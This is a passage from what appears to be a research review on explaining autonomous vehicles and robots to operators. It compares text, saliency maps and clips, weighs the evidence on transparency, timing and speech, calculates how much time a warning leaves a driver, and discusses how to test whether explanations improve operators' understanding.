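The most useful experiment for a designer today would compare a multimodal model's text with clips, maps or trees, using operators of an autonomous system as participants. No such experiment appears to have been published since 2025. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) reviewed research up to early 2024 on explaining multimodal models and concluded that systematic comparisons of explanation methods were scarce.

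Several recent experiments come close to comparing language with other forms of explanation. In *Trust Through Transparency*, Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025) gave a mobile robot both text from a vision-language model and heat maps. Most of their 30 participants preferred explanations in real time, but that result doesn't separate the text from the maps. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares watching a robot's behaviour with reading a sentence about what the robot is unsure of, but the sentence comes from a fixed template. In their study of the robot guide dog, Young and colleagues varied only the information behind the text and how often the robot spoke.

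The closest comparison uses a language model without images. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) trained controllers to find a key and unlock a door in a simple grid world. Software converted 50 episodes of each controller's play into text describing what the controller saw and did, and GPT-4 Turbo summarised the text. According to one summary, a controller with a short field of view kept to the right-hand wall until it met an obstacle. The alternative to the written summary was a video of 20 important moments selected by an established algorithm.

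Of 192 participants, 75.5% thought the text summary was better for understanding the controller's overall behaviour. Participants then matched a summary to one of three short videos of different controllers. They did better than chance with both kinds of summary, and their results did not differ significantly between the two kinds for any of the controllers. For one controller, people who had read the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

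Text did as well as video here, but in Ms. Pac-Man, text describing the agent's next action did much worse than clips. This is probably because the text here summarized 50 episodes, while the Ms. Pac-Man text described a single move. What an explanation covers may therefore matter more than whether it uses words or pictures.

The summaries were mostly accurate, with six experts accepting about 82% of their points, counting partial matches as half. One participant in the main study liked the text because it explained why the controller made unexpected turns, but the language model could only infer those reasons from the controller's behaviour. Someone watching the video would also have had to infer them, but would have known that the inference was their own.

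### Text and saliency maps in a hospital task

The best evidence directly comparing a vision-language model's text with saliency maps is older and comes from medicine. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students judged whether an AI system's suggested finding, such as pneumonia, was present in a chest X-ray. The participants were trained to read X-rays but weren't specialists. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Each person judged 80 images, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a saliency map, text, or both.

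Averaged over all the images, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the system's suggestion was wrong, people were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a saliency map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Text made people more inclined to agree with the system, whether it was right or wrong.

Participants also ranked text first on average, followed by the combination, then no explanation, then saliency maps. They estimated that the system with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier to produce suggestions. The preference for text may be part of the problem, since people check a source less carefully when they think well of it.

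The combination did best when a correct suggestion had a sound explanation or a wrong suggestion had a poor one. In these cases accuracy was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 higher than with text alone and 4.5 higher than with a map alone. A sound explanation of a wrong suggestion tended to mislead people. For the delivery vehicle, the equivalent would be a true statement about the lorry's hazard lights used to support the wrong conclusion that the lorry is parked. Operators can't know in advance which kind of case they face, so the combination isn't a dependable remedy.

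Decisions also took longer with explanations, averaging 36.0 seconds with none, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. An extra seven seconds is nearly a quarter of the time our remote assistant has to reply.

A remote assistant's work resembles this task in that both involve judging a machine's claim about an image, with enough knowledge to disagree. But an X-ray doesn't move, and the doctors weren't making decisions while a vehicle waited. The saliency maps were also easier to use than those in Ms. Pac-Man, because a doctor can check whether a map points to the part of the lung where the disease should be. Participants had no similar way to use the Ms. Pac-Man maps to check a guess about the controller's goal.

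### Comparing the methods

No experiment has tested all these forms on one task, so the ratings below combine the evidence so far with judgement. The forms include concept displays, such as CW-Net's, and text from multimodal models. "Delay" is the time needed to produce the explanation, and "attention" is how much attention the operator must give it.

| Form | Questions it can answer | Faithfulness | Delay | Attention | Known failures |
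|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which part of the image influenced this action? | Doubtful until tested | Short | Moderate | People supply the wrong reason; some maps don't depend on what the network learned |
| Similar-episode clip | How does it usually behave in this situation? What is it trying to achieve? | High as a record of behaviour, but gives no reasons | Short to find, then the length of the clip | High | Poor matches; similar goals look alike |
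| Reward forecast | What does it expect to gain, and when? Why this action and not that one? | High if the controller chooses by the forecast | Very short after retraining | High | Hard to understand; different goals can give similar forecasts |
| Counterfactual scene | What change would lead to a different action? | High for the change shown, if rerunning the controller confirms it | Under a millisecond after hours of training, or 35 to 191 seconds | Moderate to high | Impossible scenes; slow searches |
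| Fitted decision tree | What rule predicts its actions? | Depends on how closely the tree matches the controller | Very short after fitting | High for the whole tree, low for its current outcome | Oversimplified rules; whole trees can distract |
| Concept display | Which named conditions is the planner responding to? | High for the scores, less certain for their names | Very short | Moderate | Wrong labels; hidden information; no sign that a backup system is in control |
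| Multimodal text | Almost anything the operator can ask in words | Low for a narrator, uncertain for written reasoning, better when the model reports tests of the controller | From about a tenth of a second to many seconds | Moderate, rising with length | Plausible but false reasons; invented details; too much agreement with wrong advice |

Multimodal text can answer a wider range of questions than the other forms of explanation, but its faithfulness also varies the most. It is useful for requesting results from the other methods and presenting them, but it can't replace those methods well.

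**Safety drivers** can't use explanations they have to read or interpret during an emergency takeover. Marks drawn over the road ahead are a better choice. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites evidence that overlays showing hazards or planned paths can improve the quality of takeovers. It also points out that displays of detected objects mainly help drivers perceive what is there, while explanations of decisions do more to help them anticipate the next manoeuvre. A driver who has to catch the car's mistakes therefore needs to see the planned path as well as boxes around other vehicles. Clips and concept displays suit training better, where drivers can learn which situations the car tends to handle badly.

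**Remote assistants** should get one short sentence next to the live video, with the path and the relevant object marked on the video so that they can check the sentence against the scene. For the lorry, the sentence should come from a test of the planner. Text alone is riskier. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) warns that vision-language models invent visual details, and that people who can't see what the model sees are especially likely to rely on it too much. Saliency maps and whole decision trees would take time that the assistant needs to watch the road.

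**Supervisors of several machines** should see a status phrase for each one, with more detail on request. They also need a single account of how the machines depend on one another. The older team summaries that Boggess and colleagues tested gave each robot its own graph, so people had to compare graphs to work out which robots would cooperate. Clips of similar episodes could help a new supervisor learn how the fleet behaves, but watching one means looking away from the other machines.

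**Teammates** have the most use for language, because they can ask follow-up questions and correct mistakes. The robot should answer from its own records, as Besch and colleagues' wheelchair robot did. A newcomer will probably benefit from a running status phrase, but an experienced teammate should be able to turn it off. A blind person walking with a robot guide dog can't use maps, clips or charts, so speech has to convey whatever those would have shown.

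## Deciding when to explain and how much to show

A remote assistant who gets a one-sentence explanation beside the live video relies on the designer's choices about how much it covers, when it appears, and whether it is written or spoken. Researchers have studied the amount of information more than timing or format, but their reviews of the evidence disagree.

### Does showing more help?

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is a systematic review of 17 experiments, selected from 1,575 screened papers. Each experiment compared versions of an automated system that disclosed more or less about what it was doing and why. The results varied with the participants' job.

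| What participants did | Experiments | Effect of showing more |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted or rejected the system's proposals | 6 | Better decisions in most of the experiments that measured them, no added workload, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervised the system and stepped in when needed | 5 | Mostly better performance, with little cost in workload |
| Only watched | 6 | Unclear, partly because few of these experiments measured performance |

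The review gives no average effect size, because some experiments reported few or no statistics. Twelve of the 17 used students or other people with no expertise in the job, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

In a later experiment with experts, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ships' navigators to interpret the display of a system that avoids collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). The display drew on a goal-directed task analysis with 11 navigators, according to the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. Its four versions differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. The researchers used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity.

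Navigators with more transparent displays had better situation awareness and no higher workload. Complex traffic generally made the display harder to understand, but with the more transparent versions, it didn't reduce navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning. However, navigators took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasons. They only had to interpret the display, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have overruled the system at the right moments.

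The least encouraging result comes from a meta-analysis, which combines the sizes of the effects in separate experiments. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. Ten of them allowed a like-for-like comparison between disclosing one more type of information and not disclosing it. Rajabiyazdi converted each result into an effect size d, the difference between the two conditions in standard deviations, and averaged them. The usual formula for such an average is

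average effect = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²)

Here vᵢ is the sampling variance of experiment i, which is larger in small experiments, and τ² is the variance of the true effect across settings.

On these ten experiments, Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

A designer needs to know τ as well as the average effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2, and that τ is 0.4. The average probably lies between −0.1 and 0.7, but the effect in one new system could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7, a serious loss, to 1.3, a huge gain.

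Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine learning model. They saw the factors that had most influenced the model's answer, its decision rules, or both. There was no evidence that any of the three displays improved performance, helped the students rely on the model more appropriately, increased their trust or reduced their workload.

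### Why the reviews disagree

Part of the disagreement is about method. Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded whether each measure had improved, worsened or stayed the same. That can reveal a pattern across different jobs, but it counts an experiment with 10 people as much as one with 176, and a tiny improvement as much as a large one. The meta-analysis takes size into account but leaves out most of the experiments.

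The review and the meta-analysis also measured different things. Some of the review's more hopeful results concern situation awareness, while the meta-analysis had so far covered only task performance. A navigator who understands the display better but takes longer to do so would show a gain in situation awareness and possibly a loss in a test of speed.

Averaging can also hide a benefit. If reasons help people judge proposals but do nothing for people who only watch, the average effect across both jobs will be small and uncertain. Rajabiyazdi tried to separate the experiments by task and by participants' skill, but eight of the ten fell into the same skill band. The slides also list checks for publication bias and study quality as still to be done. "We can't conclude that it helps" is therefore a fair summary of the ten experiments, but they don't show that it doesn't help.

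Different kinds of added information can also have different effects. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies and found that showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, while adding more information beyond that sometimes made it worse. Information about uncertainty raised usability ratings in one study and lowered them in another.

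Where the information appears may matter as much as how much there is. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* covers three experiments on nuclear power plant control. In two of them, the displays made the automation of individual components visible, and licensed operators responded faster to faults and detected more of them. In the third, automation ran whole procedures and had separate displays. The benefit disappeared, and operators noticed fewer deviations in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra displays drew attention away from the plant. The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the place of the information, so we can't tell which was responsible. Still, the result is another reason to mark the delivery vehicle's path on the assistant's video.

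### More right advice accepted, no more wrong advice caught

A larger experiment measured effect sizes for the job closest to a remote assistant's. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, participants also saw bar charts of how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

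With the charts, people accepted correct advice more often, by 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations, but they did not reject wrong advice more often. The charts contained what people needed to catch the errors. If the program had overlooked the rain, for instance, its chart had no rain symbol. Participants apparently became more willing to agree without checking more closely.

Half the participants also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. Overall this made no difference. When the program was less confident, people rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice.

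Telling people to take more care doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a similar task, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* tested feedback that told participants to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust was poorly calibrated, but their accuracy did not improve. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared decisions made under 25-second and 12-second deadlines. Showing more information improved accuracy but didn't offset the harm done by the shorter deadline.

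A longer explanation would probably make it easier for the assistant looking at the lorry to approve a good request, but it is less likely to expose a bad one. When there is room for only a few words, it is better to state the fact that would change the answer, such as the 30% chance that the lorry is queueing, than to explain fully why the vehicle has classified the lorry as parked.

### Continuous display, answers on request and triggers

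A continuous display suits information that operators check repeatedly and can take in at a glance, such as the planned path. It works poorly for sentences, as Fernandes and Sardinha found in a pilot with eight graduate students (*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, 2026).

The students played Overcooked-AI, a simplified cooking game in which two players carry onions to a pot and serve the soup. Their partner was a learned controller with two levels. The upper level chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion, and the lower level makes the moves. The subtask determines the move, so the software can report it as the real reason for the move. But the upper level chooses again at every game step, ten times a second, and often changes its choice for no reason that matters to the other player. When the screen showed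 every choice, the students couldn't follow them and concentrated on the game.

Answers on request avoid this flood, since they take up no attention until the operator wants them. But the operator has to suspect something before asking. An assistant who is sure that a school bus has no active signals, for example, won't ask what the car has detected. Fernandes and Sardinha also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a hidden person played an AI teammate. People preferred a teammate that volunteered information, but too much of it distracted them, particularly once the team had settled into a routine.

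The remaining option is to have the software issue a message when a preset condition occurs. Fernandes and Sardinha replaced the stream of messages with four triggers, ranked by priority.

| Trigger | When it fires | Typical message |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The person is on the agent's target square or one square from its path | "Excuse me, I want to serve the soup" |
| Critical path | The agent chooses a step the soup depends on, such as adding the last onion | "I'll place the onion in the pot" |
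| Distance | The agent has moved a set number of squares since its last message | "I'm going to pick up a dish" |
| Change of subtask | The upper level switches to another subtask | "Now I'll pick up an onion" |

After each message, the software waits at least six seconds before the next, so an 80-second game contains 14 at most.

The blocking and critical-path rules fire when the other player may have a decision to make. The distance rule fires whether or not anyone needs the message, and the change rule still fires on some of the controller's pointless switches. Because the six-second wait applies to every trigger, a routine "I'm going to pick up a dish" can hold back an "Excuse me" for six seconds, long enough for the two players to collide. In a vehicle, safety messages would have to be exempt from the wait.

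For the delivery vehicle, the most valuable trigger would be a change of plan while a request is open. If the lorry starts to move after the vehicle has asked to pass it, the vehicle should tell the assistant at once, before the assistant approves a request that is no longer needed.

### A language model that decides whether to speak

With fixed triggers, designers have to anticipate every situation that deserves a message. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) instead uses a language model to decide when to send one. The system is a simulated automated taxi that explains its actions to the passenger, who can ask it to drive faster, drive more carefully or stop. A controller trained by reinforcement learning then raises or lowers the speed by up to 3 metres per second at each step.

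One copy of the language model GPT-4.1-mini receives the passenger's latest request, a description of the controller's action and a summary of the surroundings. The summary covers the taxi's speed, the speed limit, the vehicle ahead, and the next traffic light and pedestrian crossing, and leaves out anything more than 50 metres away. The model has to output one of two tags, meaning "explain" or "no explanation needed". Its prompt sets out when to choose each:

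- Explain only if the action clearly conflicts with the request or delays it, and there is a clear safety reason. Slowing down after a request to go faster is an example.
- Stay silent if the action is ordinary, supports the request or has no bearing on it.
- If there are several safety reasons, consider the most critical one.

If the tag is "explain", another copy of the model writes one or two reassuring sentences about the most relevant hazard nearby.

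It is sensible to explain an action that conflicts with what the person asked for, because that is when people are most likely to wonder why. Also requiring a safety reason is less suitable for operators. If the taxi brakes on an empty road because of a fault, there is a conflict but no safety reason, so under the prompt the system would say nothing. A passenger might be content with that, but a safety driver needs to know about unexplained braking more than about any red light.

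The model that writes the message has no access to the controller's calculations. In one published example, the taxi sped up and the model wrote that this was to merge smoothly with the traffic ahead. The simulated road had one lane in each direction and the controller could change only the taxi's speed, so the taxi could not merge and was at most catching up with the cars in front.

Braoui and colleagues assessed the decisions and messages qualitatively, without passengers. They found the messages most useful when the system had delayed or overridden a request for safety reasons. Messages about small changes of speed added little, and the model generated them even though its prompt instructed it not to. A hand-written rule could detect most delayed or overridden requests, for example by comparing the request with the change in speed and ignoring changes below a threshold, and engineers could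 test it exhaustively. The language model seems more useful for wording the message than for deciding whether to send it.

### Before or after the action

The two systems also give explanations at different times. The cooking agent's messages describe what it is about to do. The taxi's model compares the request with an action the controller has already selected, so the passenger gets the reason as the car slows down or afterwards.

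An announcement gives the operator a chance to object or get out of the way, but it can turn out to be wrong. One participant in the main Overcooked experiment noticed that the agent would announce one thing and then do another. The players took the messages as promises, but each one only reported, correctly, the agent's subtask at that moment, and the controller could choose a different subtask a tenth of a second later.

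Software could announce a subtask only after it has lasted for, say, one second. That would remove many false announcements but delay every true one by a second. Fernandes and Sardinha prefer to change the controller so that it commits to a subtask for more than one step. A conventional planner already does something like this, which makes its announcements safer to rely on.

An explanation given after an action can't help the operator with that action. But by then the software has a record of what the machine did, and there may be time to rerun the controller and test the stated reason. Operators can also use these explanations to learn how the system behaves.

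Neither the cooking study nor the taxi study compared the two timings, and neither put a person in a moving vehicle. Until a study makes that comparison, the timing can reasonably depend on the decision being explained. If the operator can still change the outcome, the system should first state its planned action in as few words as possible. It can give the reason once the vehicle is safe, unless the operator needs the reason to choose a reply, as the assistant does in the lorry example.

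### Screen or speech

Spoken explanations leave the eyes free, which ought to help anyone watching a road. Fernandes and Sardinha compared speech, text and no explanations in a study of 38 people, who each played four 80-second games with the cooking agent. Of these, 14 got no explanations, 14 got text in a bar at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard the same words from a speech synthesiser.

| | No explanations | Text | Speech |
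|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per game | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Improvement per game | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

None of the differences in score or improvement was statistically significant, nor was the difference in workload ratings between text and speech. The bond, a questionnaire measure of how much people felt they were working together with the agent, was significantly weaker with speech than with text or no explanations, which did not differ significantly from each other.

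Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that a speaking agent seems to offer a partnership, which this controller can't sustain because its intentions keep changing. Players who heard it announce one intention after another without carrying them out would feel let down. If so, the lower rating was a sensible response to unreliable announcements, and operators may be better off feeling less attached to such a machine.

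A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap may be that some participants missed the text. Several people in the text group said they hadn't noticed the messages until the later games because they were looking at the middle of the screen. Placing the text next to the agent, or playing a short sound with it, would make the comparison fairer. The synthetic voice also varied with each participant's browser, and an unpleasant voice could have lowered the ratings by itself.

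### What 38 people can show

The group without explanations scored 10.8 points more than the other two groups combined. A 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations, calculated from the published figures, runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 3.5. Explanations may therefore have done real harm to performance or none, but a large benefit is unlikely for players like these, most of whom were experienced gamers.

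The comparison between text and speech is even less certain. Speech could have been anywhere from 17 points worse to 23 points better than text. Fernandes and Sardinha describe the two as equivalent, but showing that would require an interval narrow enough to rule out differences that matter.

By the study's own calculation, its sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.86 standard deviations between giving explanations and giving none, and the same chance of detecting a difference of 1.12 between text and speech. Both are large effects. Detecting a medium effect of 0.5 with the same probability would take about 64 people in each of two groups.

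Fernandes and Sardinha think the groups with explanations may have improved faster because explanations help people adapt to the agent. But the speech group improved faster because it started further behind, and it ended level with the group without explanations. A straight line through each group's average results rises from about 99 points in the first game to 133 in the last for the speech group, and from 118 to 132 for the group without explanations. Perhaps the voice distracted people until they got used to it, or perhaps the ten people in the group happened to be slower starters.

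A small sample can still reveal a large effect, and the result for the bond is the strongest in the study. Fernandes and Sardinha tested 13 scales, so they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05 / 13 = 0.0038, and the result for the bond met it with p = 0.003. But in a sample this small, only large differences can reach significance, so those that do tend to be overestimates. The speech group was also the smallest. The researchers recruited 41 people and excluded three. If they assigned people in balanced blocks, as they describe, all three came from the speech group. The study should be repeated with more people before anyone removes speech from a vehicle because of this finding.

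Text is clearly better than speech for some operators. Someone supervising ten robots would struggle to follow ten voices, and can skim text but not a recording. A remote assistant already has to look at the screen, so reading a sentence next to the lorry takes little extra effort.

### A time budget for a warning

For a safety driver, arithmetic settles much of the question. The time left after a warning is

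time left = time until the hazard − generation − reading or listening − reaction

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is five seconds, or about 70 metres, from a stopped lorry. Braking firmly at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop, a distance it covers in one second at 50 km/h. The driver therefore has to start braking at least one second before the car would reach the lorry.

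The table assumes that people read four words a second and that a speech synthesiser speaks two and a half. A fixed message takes 0.1 seconds to produce, and one from a language model takes 1.5. For reaction time, the table uses the two averages from the takeover research described at the start, 1.1 seconds from manufacturers' reports and 2.7 from the research literature.

| Warning | Generation | Reading or listening | Time left, 1.1 s reaction | Time left, 2.7 s reaction |
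|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Brake", fixed and spoken | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 3.4 s | 1.8 s |
| Eight words, fixed, on screen | 0.1 s | 2.0 s | 1.8 s | 0.2 s |
| Eight words, fixed, spoken | 0.1 s | 3.2 s | 0.6 s | −1.0 s |
| Eight words, language model, on screen | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 0.4 s | −1.2 s |
| Eight words, language model, spoken | 1.5 s | 3.2 s | −0.8 s | −2.4 s |

Only the single word leaves enough time for both the faster and the slower driver. The fixed sentence on the screen leaves enough time only for the faster driver, and reading it means looking away from the road. The two sentences from the language model come too late for both drivers.

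The sum slightly overestimates the time needed, because the measured reaction times start at the alert and already include noticing it. People can also act before a message ends, which is a good reason to put the action first. A driver who hears "Brake, stopped lorry ahead" can respond after 0.4 seconds and take in the reason while braking.

The same calculation gives the longest message a driver can use. With five seconds to the hazard and a reaction time of 2.7 seconds, 5 − 0.1 − 2.7 − 1.0 leaves 1.2 seconds, enough to read four words or hear three. The taxi's software reports only what is within 50 metres. With that limit, the car would reach the hazard in 3.6 seconds, leaving no time for any words. The taxi's published message about a traffic light has 28 words and would take about 11 seconds to speak. Even at the simulated taxi's average speed of 4.5 metres per second, the message would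 finish just as the taxi reached the light.

The remote assistant has 30 seconds, which leaves time for much more explanation. Reading a 12-word sentence takes three seconds, and the 1.5 seconds a language model takes hardly matter.

Both reaction times in the table are averages, and a warning also has to work for slower people. A driver who needs five seconds to react would hit the lorry even if the warning were only the word "Brake". For that driver, the car has to start braking by itself and explain why afterwards.

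## Testing whether operators understand the system better

An explanation that appears in time and takes only a second to read can still leave the operator with a false picture of the vehicle. Researchers can check for this in several ways. The tests that require the fewest resources involve no people, while the most informative ask people to predict what the machine will do.

### Similarity to a reference text

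Suppose an expert has written a reference explanation for the delivery vehicle: "The vehicle is passing because the lorry has been still for 40 seconds." BLEU, a measure that comes from machine translation, scores a generated explanation by how many of its words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) gives the formula

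BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the explanation's n-word sequences that occur in the reference. The weight wₙ is usually 1/4 for each n from 1 to 4, and BP penalizes explanations shorter than the reference.

Changing "passing" to "waiting" produces a sentence that shares 12 of its 13 words with the reference, 10 of its 12 word pairs, 8 of its 11 triples and 6 of its 10 four-word sequences. Its BLEU score is 0.76 out of 1, although an operator who believed the sentence would expect the opposite action. "Going round, as nothing has moved there for over half a minute" gives roughly the right reason but scores 0, because it has no word pairs in common with the reference. CIDEr, another common measure, also compares words rather than meanings, though it gives rare words more weight, so "lorry" counts for more than "the".

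Published figures on how well these scores match human ratings seem to conflict. *LingoQA* (2023), a set of questions and answers about driving videos, reports correlations of about 0.88 for both BLEU and CIDEr. In *e-ViL* (2021), which covers explanations of answers about images, the best correlation for any automatic measure was 0.293, and on one dataset BLEU and CIDEr had no significant correlation with human ratings. The figures probably differ because *LingoQA* compared average scores for 17 models, while *e-ViL* compared 3,566 explanations individually. Averaging over hundreds of answers cancels out many of the errors. BLEU may therefore help rank models, but is a poor guide to whether a particular message would mislead an operator.

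These measures are still in use. *LMAD* (2025) reports that DriveLM, a popular driving benchmark, bases a fifth of its total score on word overlap and two fifths on a rating from ChatGPT.

### Scores from a language-model judge

A language-model judge grades text against instructions or a reference answer. The judge in *LingoQA* receives a question, a person's answer and the driving model's answer, and estimates whether the model's answer is correct. It agreed with human labels 95% of the time, and its average scores for 17 models correlated with people's at 0.993. Unlike BLEU, it can recognise paraphrases. But it isn't given the video, and its score only shows whether an answer agrees with a person's, not whether a reader would learn anything from it.

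A useless explanation can therefore score well. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) gave vision-language models driving questions with completely black images. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o scored about 95% as high as it had with real images. For planning questions, its score from a language-model judge fell only from 75.75 to 73.21. The models gave general advice, such as keeping a safe distance, which suits almost any road. "The vehicle is keeping a safe distance from the lorry and proceeding with caution" would probably score well too, but it wouldn't tell the remote assistant whether the vehicle was going to pass or wait.

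More recent models have similar problems. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, found that six open-source models gave confident driving decisions without an image. They also showed that an overall score can hide a bias towards one answer. Two of the models each answered 66.7% of yes-or-no questions about bad weather correctly. One did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no. The other tended to answer no whatever the picture showed, so it got 85.8% right when the answer was no and 43.8% when it was yes.

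### Ratings of satisfaction and clarity

Asking people whether an explanation was clear or satisfying can reveal wording that annoys or confuses them, but not whether they have understood the system. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations tended to get higher ratings from both people and language models.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested whether people's ratings can be used to tell useful explanations from empty ones. Its 189 participants practised choosing the age at which people should claim a US state pension to get the most money. One group got no explanations, another got explanations with no new information, and the third got useful ones. All three then took a test without help. The group with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the group with empty ones, which did no better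 than the group with none. Yet participants found the empty and useful explanations equally satisfying.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* reports a similar result for simulated rescue robots. The 29 participants predicted a robot's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. Some explanations were based on a decision tree fitted to the robot's behaviour and others on a sample of its past moves. The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times higher with the tree-based explanations, but participants didn't significantly prefer either kind. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the robot's strategy but still liked it at least as much, because it could have been true of a robot with a different strategy. In the Ms. Pac-Man experiment, self-reported understanding was no better a guide to how well participants understood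 the system.

### Questions while the simulation is frozen

The situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), another of Endsley's methods, tests what people know about a scene. The researcher stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks questions, then compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) used it with videos of a self-driving car. The questions included which road user was in front of the car and what might happen if the video resumed.

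For the delivery vehicle, a researcher could blank the assistant's screen ten seconds into a request and ask:

- Were the lorry's hazard lights on?
- Why does the vehicle need approval?
- What will the vehicle do if a car comes the other way?

Only the last two questions test knowledge of the vehicle rather than the road. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), a study of people working alongside a robot, the researchers paused the robot at fixed points in the task, whited out the person's headset display, and asked three questions about the surroundings and three about the robot.

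*A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) describes such freezes as direct and objective, but intrusive and hard to use outside a simulator. Remote assistants are easier to test this way than safety drivers, because a researcher can replay recorded requests and pause the replay at any point. The method needs plenty of data. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), which tested vibrating alerts on people playing a game in a self-driving car, cites Endsley's advice to present each question at least 30 times over an experiment. Its own questions each appeared about 30 to 80 times, which may still have been too few to detect some effects.

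### Designing a prediction test

In a prediction test, people predict what the system will do in a new situation. Operators need a mental model mainly to make such predictions. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) measured how well people predicted a model's output before and after they saw explanations. The explanations they rated among the best did not clearly improve their predictions.

The test should use situations that the explanation doesn't cover. "Passing because the lorry has been still for 40 seconds" states what the vehicle does in the current scene, so an operator can answer a question about that scene correctly by repeating the explanation, without understanding the system. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) avoids this problem by using questions about altered versions of the original case.

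The most useful test situations are those in which different beliefs about the system would lead operators to predict different behaviour. In the lorry example, the planner treats any vehicle as parked after 40 seconds and ignores hazard lights. The table applies when the oncoming lane is clear.

| New situation | What the vehicle plans | Prediction of someone who thinks hazard lights matter |
|---|---|---|
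| Van still for 60 seconds, hazard lights on | Pass | Pass |
| Lorry still for 60 seconds, hazard lights off | Pass | Wait |
| Lorry still for 15 seconds, hazard lights on | Wait | Pass |
| Car queueing at a red light for 50 seconds, hazard lights off | Pass, which is a mistake | Wait |

The van case can't show which of the two beliefs someone holds, because both lead to the same prediction. The case of the queueing car is the most useful, because an assistant who foresees this mistake can watch for it.

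A test therefore needs plenty of failures as well as successes. If the vehicle behaves sensibly in 95% of test cases, someone who ignores the explanation and always predicts sensible behaviour will score 95%. The researcher should report scores for failures and successes separately, because an explanation might make people expect failure in every case. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) focused on failures. It randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not and asked them what had caused an agent's mistakes.

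The control group should get a message of the same length that contains nothing useful, such as "The vehicle has assessed the situation and selected a suitable way to continue." The benefit of the explanation is then

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy with the uninformative message

Random assignment matters because, if everyone takes the test first without explanations and then with them, practice can also raise scores. If each person tries two kinds of explanation, the researcher should vary which comes first, as Boggess and colleagues did.

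People may also make correct predictions from common sense. To address this, Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, showed mud as yellow squares and charging stations as green hexagons, so participants had to learn from the robot's behaviour which shapes it would avoid. They then predicted its route through layouts they had never seen. Correcting examples of wrong behaviour and explaining their reasoning seemed to help people remember how the robot behaved, which is a good reason to repeat a prediction test later.

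Operators should rate their confidence in each prediction. Suppose those given the uninformative message are 60% confident on average and right 60% of the time, while those given the explanation are 85% confident and right 65% of the time. The explanation has improved accuracy by five points but has also made operators overconfident by 20 points.

### A large rise in confidence and a small rise in accuracy

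In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, published in January 2026, Hong and Roth asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They later repeated the task with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

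The results depended on the type of follow-up question.

| How the follow-up differed from the original question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It added relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| It replaced a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
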